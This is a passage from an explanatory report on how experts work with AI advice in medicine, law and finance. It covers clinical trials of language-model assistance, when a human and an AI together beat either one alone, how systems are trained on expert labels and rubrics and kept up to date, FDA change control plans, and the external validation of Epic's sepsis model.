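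The average is now mainly of historical interest. Nearly all the experiments predate the wide use of language models, and many participants were students or online workers doing tasks that researchers had designed for the experiments. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The finding that it matters whether the human or the AI performs better alone has held up well, and it also appears in more recent clinical data.

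### Physicians with language models

A large language model can discuss a whole case with a doctor, whereas CheXpert could only give probabilities. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

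The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial leaves open both a useful benefit and a small harm. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

Some of the physicians may never have received the advice that GPT-4 was capable of giving, so the trial does not show that they ignored excellent advice. The researchers had refined the prompt that produced the 92%, while the physicians wrote their own, and nine of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used such a model at most once before. The 92% also comes from only three runs through the six cases.

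Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, removed much of this obstacle. They used the same cases and scoring with 70 clinicians, but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions in advance, so a clinician only had to paste in the case. The model then analysed it, compared its own diagnoses with the clinician's, pointed out where they disagreed and criticised both sets.

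The clinicians' average score without AI was 75%. With the new system, it was 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either assisted average. Better-designed assistance therefore closed most of the gap, but the assisted clinicians did not outperform the AI.

The 75% in the trial came from the first answers of clinicians who then consulted the AI. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look at the case may account for part of these clinicians' improvement. The AI also made some of their answers worse, with the score for the final diagnosis and next steps falling in 12 cases and rising in 52.

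Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician can influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of the cases where it had received her answer first, compared with 3% of those where it had not, even though the model was instructed to disregard her answer. This influence makes the overlap problem worse, because a clinician who takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation may be counting her own opinion twice.

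Other trials have given mixed results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians made decisions about testing and treatment. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In a randomised trial in rheumatology, doctors who used Prof. Valmed, a language model certified in the European Union for medical use, were no more accurate but needed less time, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

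Larger gains have appeared where physicians had more room to improve. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* had 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnose 40 cases, then review suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Without a control group, the study cannot separate the effect of the suggestions from the effect of seeing each case again, but a second look alone is unlikely to explain a rise of about 25 points.

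The way a model presents its advice may explain some of the variation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the format of the advice had a large effect overall. Physicians' accuracy was 5 percentage points higher with standard output and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses, but both differences could have been chance.

Reviewers have drawn different lessons from these trials. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that AI helps clinicians with well-defined detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. The evidence on detection is strong. In one colonoscopy trial, doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 54.8% of patients with AI, compared with 40.4% without it. Doctors can immediately check the spot the system highlights, which may make good advice easier to recognise.

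The claim about open-ended diagnosis is weaker, because Sánchez bases it only on the trial by Goh and colleagues and does not consider the later trial by Everett and colleagues. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and concluded, more cautiously, that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform the AI alone and that the evidence remains highly uncertain.

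A formula can sometimes combine human judgement with AI predictions better than a person does. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* reports that Zöller and colleagues pooled physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The pooled diagnoses were more accurate than those of the physicians or the models alone, so the physicians had something to contribute, as the radiologists did in the X-ray experiment. Much of the difficulty is in getting one person to combine the two in her head, case by case.

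### When the combination can beat both

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly what complementarity requires. They consider an expert who makes a yes-or-no judgement, sees the AI's and then decides. If she keeps every answer on which the two agree, she beats both herself alone and the AI alone if, and only if, two conditions hold:

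- *Human correction*: when she overrides the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right.
- *Algorithmic correction*: when she gives up her own answer for the AI's, she was wrong more often than right.

Compared with the AI alone, an expert gets one more case right each time she overrides wrong advice and one fewer each time she overrides right advice. Every other case comes out the same, so her lead over the AI is the number of wrong recommendations she overrides minus the number of right ones she overrides. The same reasoning gives her lead over her unassisted score.

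In the earlier invented example of 100 cases, the expert met the condition for algorithmic correction but not the one for human correction, because she was right in only 6 of her 12 overrides. She therefore scored higher than she had alone but only matched the AI.

If the expert sometimes abandons an answer that she and the AI share, her total gains one correct case for each shared mistake she corrects and loses one for each shared right answer she drops. She can still be more accurate than either the AI or her own unaided judgement if her gains from the disagreements outweigh any net loss from these changes.

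Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven sets of clinical data. In every set, clinicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The last two columns show how often they kept that answer when the AI disagreed.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Assisted clinician | Overrode wrong advice | Overrode right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
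| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Assisted clinicians were more accurate than both unassisted clinicians and the AI alone (complementarity) in the last three tasks. These are also the three tasks in which unassisted clinicians were more accurate than the AI, which matches the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. Algorithmic correction held in all seven sets, so wherever complementarity failed, the cause was clinicians' overrides of the AI. The AI was simulated in five of the sets. Both real systems, for colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays, produced complementarity, but two systems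 are too few to rule out coincidence.

In the four failures, clinicians seem to have corrected the AI readily enough but rejected too much of its good advice. Campagner and colleagues instead call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it. But by their counts, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of the disagreements in these tasks. With the knee scans, they resisted the AI in 202 of the 223 cases where only they had been right, but accepted its correction in only 46 of the 284 cases where only the AI had been right. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment also gave the AI too little weight.

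Experts can achieve complementarity without handling AI advice perfectly. In a study of ulcerative colitis, clinicians rejected the AI's useful corrections about twice as often as they accepted them (345 times against 174). They still outperformed the AI because they were usually right when they overrode it.

An expert's possible gain over the AI is also limited. If she keeps every answer on which they agree, the gain can be no larger than the share of cases in which only she is right, which was 10 in 100 in the invented example. That share tends to shrink as systems improve, while each mistaken override still replaces a right answer with a wrong one. An expert who reads the same image as a very accurate AI will therefore find it hard to add anything. She has a better chance if she has information that the system lacks, as the radiologists did when they had the patient's history.

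## Training the system on expert judgement and keeping it up to date

The AI systems that experts consult were usually trained on the judgement of other experts, who may have labelled cases with the right answer, compared pairs of outputs, or written down what a good answer should contain. The method depends mostly on the task. A radiologist can label a mammogram with a short answer, while a legal memo can be good or bad in many ways at once.

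### Labels

A label is the answer the developer wants the system to give for a case, such as "cancer". During training, the system assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make the labelled answers more probable. The usual measure of error is the log loss, −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the system gave to the labelled answer. The loss is 0.11 when *p* is 90% and 2.30 when *p* is 10%, so it is largest when the system is confident in a wrong answer.

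The procedure treats every label as true, so the system also learns the labellers' mistakes. Vara's developers could check some of their radiologists' labels against biopsies. Where no such test exists, as with most chest conditions, the label depends on specialists' judgement alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls the agreed right answer the "reference standard". In its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks the manufacturer for a written protocol of how clinicians reach this answer when it depends on their interpretation.

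### Comparisons between outputs

An expert can often say which of two drafts is better more easily than she can write the ideal one. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. If draft A has the score *a* and draft B has the score *b*, the probability that an expert prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

The model's predictions depend only on the difference between the scores. Suppose lawyers compare drafts of a contract clause and prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is higher than B's by log 3, or about 1.1. If they prefer B to C two times out of three, the odds are 2 to 1 and B's score is higher than C's by log 2, or about 0.7. The model then predicts that they would prefer A to C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two drafts.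 It assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If the lawyers preferred C to A, no set of scores could fit all three preferences.

Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts a score for any new output. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. A comparison shows which draft the expert preferred but not why, so the reward model may learn to favour sound legal reasoning or only good writing. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) criticise preference rankings as noisy and hard to interpret, and use written criteria instead.

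### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader checks one at a time. PRBench has rubrics for 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 19,356 criteria written by 182 professionals. The legal contributors have a law degree, and those in finance have a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years of experience.

Each professional first wrote a question that she, her colleagues or her clients would really ask, then wrote 10 to 30 criteria for the answer. Each criterion had to test a single point, be clearly true or false of an answer, and contain everything a grader needed to check it. She chose how serious each criterion was before giving it a weight. Essential criteria earned 8 to 10 points, optional details earned 1 to 3, and errors that made an answer invalid or harmful subtracted 8 to 10. A second expert reviewed and edited the work, and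 software checked it for breaches of the rules. Independent experts then judged the finished criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them.

Here is an invented rubric for a question about splitting up a company:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the tax rule that applies | +10 | Yes |
| States the filing deadline | +6 | No |
| Recommends checking state law | +4 | Yes |
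| Relies on a repealed rule | −8 | Yes |

The answer earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of the 20 available points, a score of 0.3. PRBench takes its scoring method from HealthBench, an earlier medical benchmark that involved 262 physicians, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

Experts agree more readily on whether a criterion is sound than on whether an answer meets it. When pairs of experts graded answers to 101 PRBench tasks, their agreement was 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (0.605). A developer can therefore use a language model to grade answers, which makes it practical to use rubric scores as the reward in training. The experts then influence the system through the criteria they write, without seeing most of the answers.

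A rubric can make such a grader much more reliable. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), the correlation between an AI grader's scores and those of human experts rose from 0.204 without a rubric to 0.627 with one. Someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions for the grader's quality scores, so part of the gain may reflect weak instructions.

It's less clear that experts must write every criterion themselves. The 2026 survey reports that replacing a language model's criteria with expert ones raised graders' accuracy by about 27% on one benchmark. But *FinAutoRubric* (2026) generates financial rubrics automatically with guidance from experts, and when three analysts compared its rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 questions, a majority preferred the expert rubric for only five. The analysts worked in-house, and the two kinds of rubric used visibly different point systems, so this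 is a favourable test of the automatic method.

The automatic method is attractive because expert work is expensive. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, had three experts work in turn on each task and paid each of them $44 to $74 for a reference answer and rubric. It has 12,337 criteria, or about 19 per task, which implies some 650 tasks and a total cost of roughly $86,000 to $143,000. Experts could have to redo some of that work whenever the law changes.

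### When experts disagree

Some disagreements between experts disappear when they have the same information. The right legal answer can depend on the country or state, so PRBench encouraged its contributors to indicate the jurisdiction in their questions. In *LexRubric*, legal experts agreed on common standards before they wrote criteria for individual tasks. Other disagreements are about what counts as good work. The graders in *FrontierFinance* disagreed about whether a financial model was easy to verify and maintain, but rarely about whether a number was correct.

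Suppose three of five radiologists see pneumonia in an X-ray and two don't. A developer who takes the majority view labels the case "pneumonia" and trains the system to give it the same probability as a unanimous case. If she instead uses the 60% share as the label, the log loss is lowest when the system also gives 60%. A radiologist who later uses the system can then see that her colleagues might disagree, and the system can pass uncertain cases to a human more reliably. But a 60% share of the votes is not necessarily a 60% chance of disease, because all five radiologists may be prone to the same mistake.

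A senior expert can settle disputed cases, though the system then learns that person's habits. With a panel, the result depends on who is on it. In 18 of the *FinAutoRubric* questions, the automatic rubric had more criteria than the expert one. The three analysts made 54 judgements on these questions and chose the expert rubric 13 times, but one of them never chose it.

Comparisons can hide disagreement altogether. If half the lawyers strongly prefer a cautious draft and the other half a bold one, the Bradley–Terry model gives both drafts the same score, just as it would if every lawyer were indifferent. A developer who wants to serve both groups has to record who made each choice.

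### Expert opinion or later outcomes

A developer can also train the system to predict what happens later, such as whether a patient dies in hospital or a borrower repays a loan. An expert's opinion is available immediately for almost any case, but a system that learns only from opinions also learns the errors experts share. It can still outperform a typical expert, because averaging several opinions removes some individual mistakes.

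Outcomes can show that the whole profession is wrong, but they take time and may measure something slightly different from what the expert cares about. For example, court records show whether a released person was rearrested or reconvicted, but not whether they committed a crime that went undetected.

Experts' actions also change the outcomes that the system learns from. Suppose doctors recognise that a certain group of patients is in great danger, treat them at once and save most of them. A system that learns only from whether patients died may rate these patients as low risk and advise against the urgent treatment that saved them. The developer has to record the treatment as well, and estimate what would have happened without it.

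A system can use opinions for some of its parts and outcomes for others. A biopsy is a better guide than a radiologist's opinion to whether a lump is cancer, but it can't settle whether a small chance of cancer justifies the worry and cost of more tests. That is a judgement about values, which patients and the public have a claim to make as well as doctors.

### Why a released system goes out of date

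Even a system trained on excellent labels can become less suitable after release because of drift, a change over time in the cases it receives or in the right answers to them. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner or begin to treat older patients.

A change in how common a disease is can make a system's advice less reliable even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose both are 90%. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, 100 patients produce nine correct alarms and nine false ones, so half the alarms are right. In general practice, where 1% have it, 1,000 patients produce nine correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only one alarm in 12 is right. A doctor who learned to trust the alarms in the clinic would trust them too much in general practice, and the developer would need to adjust the system's probabilities for the new setting.

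Professional standards change as well. If a new guideline lowers the blood pressure at which doctors should begin treatment, many old labels become wrong even though the patients are the same. Collecting more cases labelled under the old standard won't help. Experts have to revise the labels or the rubric.

A system may also gain new kinds of users. In PRBench, 47% of the legal questions are written from the perspective of a non-expert, such as a client. A client may need a warning that a lawyer would find obvious, so a rubric that works for lawyers may reward answers that mislead clients.

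A developer can retrain on a schedule or wait for a trigger. The FDA guidance gives as examples a certain quantity of new data and an observed drift in the data. Changes in the patients or equipment are visible at once, but a fall in accuracy may not show until outcomes are known. A rise in overrides can be an earlier sign of that fall, though it could also mean that new staff trust the system less.

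### Learning from corrections and overrides

Experts produce new training data whenever they correct a system. An override can serve as a label, and a doctor's edits to an AI-drafted note show that she prefers her version to the original. These examples are current and take little extra work to collect, but they record what experts did, which can differ from what was right. For instance, a doctor may leave a sentence unchanged because it is accurate or because she didn't read it.

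The final decision may also contain the system's own error. In the invented example of 100 yes-or-no cases from the first section, the AI was right in 85 and the expert in 80 before she saw its advice. Afterwards she was right in 85. A developer who wants to retrain the AI could use either her first opinions or her final decisions as labels:

| Labels | Wrong labels | AI errors they correct | Right AI answers they mark as wrong |
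|---|---|---|---|
| First opinions | 20 | 10 of 15 | 15 of 85 |
| Final decisions | 15 | 6 of 15 | 6 of 85 |

The final decisions are more accurate overall, but they correct fewer of the AI's errors. In nine cases the expert ended up agreeing with a wrong answer from the AI, so a system retrained on these decisions learns that those answers were right. It may then give them with more confidence, which could persuade more experts to follow them. Measuring the AI against the final decisions would also overstate its accuracy, because it agrees with 88 of them but was right in only 85 cases.

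The developer can do better by keeping both records. If a reliable third expert settles only the 25 cases where the AI and the first opinion disagree, the only mistakes left are the five they share. This works only if the software stores the expert's opinion before it shows her the AI's advice. Otherwise nobody can tell which agreements were independent.

Another problem is that experts often see outcomes only for the option they chose. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have returned to court if released. In the German screening programme, 19% of the alerts that radiologists accepted led to a diagnosis of breast cancer. The share among the rejected alerts was still unknown at publication, but it is probably smaller, since radiologists accepted the alerts that looked most suspicious. If Vara's developers labelled all the rejected cases as healthy,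 they would teach the system to miss the same kinds of cancer as any the radiologists missed. If they left those cases out, the system would learn from a selection of cases that looked unusually suspicious.

Statisticians can partly correct for the selection by giving more weight to outcomes from the kinds of cases that experts rarely follow up. If radiologists follow up a quarter of the alerts of a certain kind, each outcome from that group counts four times. The method fails for alerts of a kind they never follow up, because there are no outcomes to weight. It also fails if their choice depends on something the data don't record, such as a patient's remark about a new pain. A hospital can avoid much of the problem by sending a random sample of rejected alerts to a second radiologist and by waiting for later diagnoses.

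All these methods need someone to establish when the expert was right to overrule the system. *What happens when experts overrule the system* discusses that question.

### When a more accurate update makes the team worse

Experts gradually learn where a system fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update can make this knowledge harmful. Their companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor, unaware of the change, keeps trusting it for them.

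Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with online workers who had to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, a worker could accept the AI's answer or pay to compute the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its answer would earn nothing on average. To earn money, workers had to learn the rule behind its errors, for example that it was wrong about blue squares.

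Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers received an AI that was 85% accurate. The workers did better if the update introduced no new errors, for instance if the AI now failed only on small blue squares. If it did introduce new errors, they did worse than workers who kept the old AI, because they had to learn a new rule.

The researchers designed the game so that nobody could become an expert at the task itself. The game therefore shows how an incompatible update can do harm, but not how much it harms professionals. Workers also learned the result of each choice immediately. A doctor who learns the outcome months later, or never, would probably take longer to notice that the system had changed.

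To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score. It is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right

Suppose an old model is right in 80 of 100 cases and a new one in 85, but the new one fails in 10 cases that the old one got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
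|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 70/80, or 0.875. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the new model would be right in 85% of the old model's 80 successes, for a score of 0.85. The new model has preserved only slightly more of those successes than expected by chance.

A user might have learned exactly where the old model fails, accept its answer in the other 80 cases, and always get the remaining 20 right herself, so that the team gets all 100 right. If she treats the new model the same way, she accepts its 10 new errors and the team gets only 90 right. With the payments in the game, her earnings per 100 cases fall from $3.20 to $1.20, then rise to $3.40 once she has learned the new model's errors. On average, she therefore loses as much on each case she handles with her old expectations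 as she gains on ten later cases.

Ordinary training takes no account of the old model. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

new training loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases that the old model got right)

The developer chooses λ. A value of 0 gives ordinary training, and a value of 1 counts errors twice on cases the old model got right. If every error has a loss of 1 and λ is 1, the new model in the table has a total loss of 10 × 2 + 5 = 25, compared with 20 for the old model. Training would therefore favour the old model over this update, and push towards one that keeps more of the old successes. The two losses are equal at λ = 0.5.

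Bansal and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way on data about repeat offending, credit risk and hospital deaths, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. Accuracy improved every time, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A first model trained on only 200 examples is crude, so updates to mature products may change less. With the penalty, the researchers could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but raising it further made the new model noticeably less accurate.

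Full compatibility with the previous version is therefore not always worth the loss of accuracy. New errors do the most harm when the user trusts the system, and users differ in what they trust it to do. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the penalty for new errors to individual users and obtained better trade-offs between compatibility and accuracy on average, though some users benefited far more than others. But separate versions for each user would make it harder for colleagues to warn one another about errors, so a hospital may prefer one version for everyone, with a clear notice of what has changed.

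### New versions of language models

A lawyer or doctor who uses a commercial language model cannot control its training, and the vendor may retire the version she knows. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how answers changed when OpenAI moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and then to GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model each of 900 test questions 50 times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

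| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

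Every update made the answers to some questions reliably worse, even where the average score rose. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still gave mixed results, so performance on a routine task that the models nearly always get right would probably change less. The 3.9-point fall in following instructions almost vanished when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A lawyer reading the answer might not notice such differences, but a program that expects an exact format could fail.

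Model updates are especially likely to worsen performance on requirements that the user never stated. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) studied updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families. When the instructions didn't mention a requirement, performance on it fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim. Professionals leave many such expectations unstated because their colleagues already share them. Writing them into the instructions offers some protection.

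Detailed instructions can be less stable than simple ones when the underlying model is updated, though. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models that judge whether a document answers a search query. After an update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5, 4.8% of judgements got worse under a simple prompt and 11.5% under one based on a rubric. Such changes also matter when developers use a language model to grade a system's answers. If they update the grader and the system at the same time, they can't tell which update changed the scores.

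Firms would benefit from knowing in advance which answers an update will make worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign that works for every kind of task. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better for harder mathematics and code. Where a signal works, a firm could use the old model for the doubtful cases, as long as the vendor still offers it. A firm can also keep a set of its own past cases and run them several times on each new version before its experts switch.

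### Planning changes in advance: the US rules for medical devices

Medical regulators face a related difficulty. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If every retraining required a new application, manufacturers would have a reason to leave outdated systems in use. But letting them retrain without permission would allow them to replace the system the FDA had examined with one it had not.

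The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. A manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. The agency finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Presenters in an FDA webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), stressed that the plan is optional. It has three parts:

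- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also specifies whether the change will be automatic, and whether it will be the same at every hospital.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test the result and release the update. It includes the criteria that the new version must meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol limits the risks.

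If a new version fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the change out. The tests compare the new version with both the original device and the latest one, so that a series of small losses doesn't go unnoticed. The 2024 text also recommends telling users about updates, such as through a version history, and includes a question about whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning to an earlier version.

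Changes outside the plan usually need a new submission if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. So do planned changes that the manufacturer carries out in a different way, in most cases. The 2024 guidance illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
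| Analysis of skin lesions | Use on more phones that meet the camera specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Advice on ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients with little earlier data | The same retraining with a different reference standard |
| Check of feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |

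In the ventilator example, the manufacturer had permission to retrain the system for those patients, but not to change the standard for judging whether its answers were right. A new professional guideline could put another manufacturer in the same position, because its old reference standard would no longer match good practice. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 version also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

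A plan doesn't guarantee that an update will be compatible with what doctors have learned about the old version. A new version can meet its targets for sensitivity and specificity and still misdiagnose patients whom the old one diagnosed correctly. A manufacturer could add a minimum compatibility score to its criteria, or at least describe the new errors in its notice to users.

Few manufacturers used the option at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan. Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has since changed under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the update had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The manufacturer also had to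 check that it was no worse for particular groups of patients. Other countries may follow, since an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

The approach works best when the manufacturer controls the model and can specify its changes in advance. A company that builds a medical device on another firm's language model may not know when the next version will come or what will change. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

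## Validating the system before and during use

A single case rarely shows whether a system works well. A mathematician can check an AI-written proof line by line, but if a system estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, the estimate isn't proved wrong whether or not the patient develops it. Researchers therefore judge such a system on its record over many cases, ideally in several stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
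|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The developer tests the model on cases left out of training | Whether the model learned a general pattern | Whether the pattern holds elsewhere |
| External validation | Researchers test it on data from other places or periods | Whether its accuracy carries over | How it works with live data |
| Silent trial | The system runs in daily work, but nobody sees its output | Its accuracy and number of alarms on site | Whether experts would act on the advice |
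| Reader study | Experts judge past cases with and without the system | How the advice changes their decisions | Whether they would decide the same way in real work |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients get AI-supported care | Whether the AI improves results | Other places, later versions and unmeasured outcomes |
| Monitoring in use | Users compare the advice with what happened | Whether performance lasts | What would have happened without the system |

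Few systems go through every stage. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that US health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic records software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis during a hospital stay. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to Sánchez.

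Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. The company gave the model's area under the curve (AUC) as 0.76 to 0.83. AUC, the ranking measure used in the X-ray experiment, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is chance.

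Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which was within Epic's recommended range:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
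| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Of the 843 patients it found, only 183 had doctors who were slow to give antibiotics, which is where an alert could have helped most.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the labels for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its start from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Held-out cases can't reveal a flaw like this, because their labels share it. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health agencies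 and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened.

*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that measured how much the timing matters. When the researchers counted every score during the stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those from before the first order for a blood culture. They think the model may have relied on tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis. Such an alarm can look accurate in a retrospective evaluation but be of no use to a doctor who has already ordered the blood culture.

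Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It said the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before real use. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

The point about the cut-off is only partly convincing. A higher cut-off would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and would have missed more. The choice of cut-off also can't explain the low AUC, which takes all possible cut-offs into account. Finding the 183 patients could have been a real benefit, though there were about 38 alerts for each of them. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own definition of sepsis. But a hospital wants such a model to find patients before its doctors do, and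 the Michigan test came closer to measuring that.

External validations of the first model gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In a meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models.

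### Why a hospital has to test a system on its own patients

Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. One hospital uses it where 5% of patients have the condition, and another where 1% do. These are the results for 1,000 patients in each:

| | 5% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
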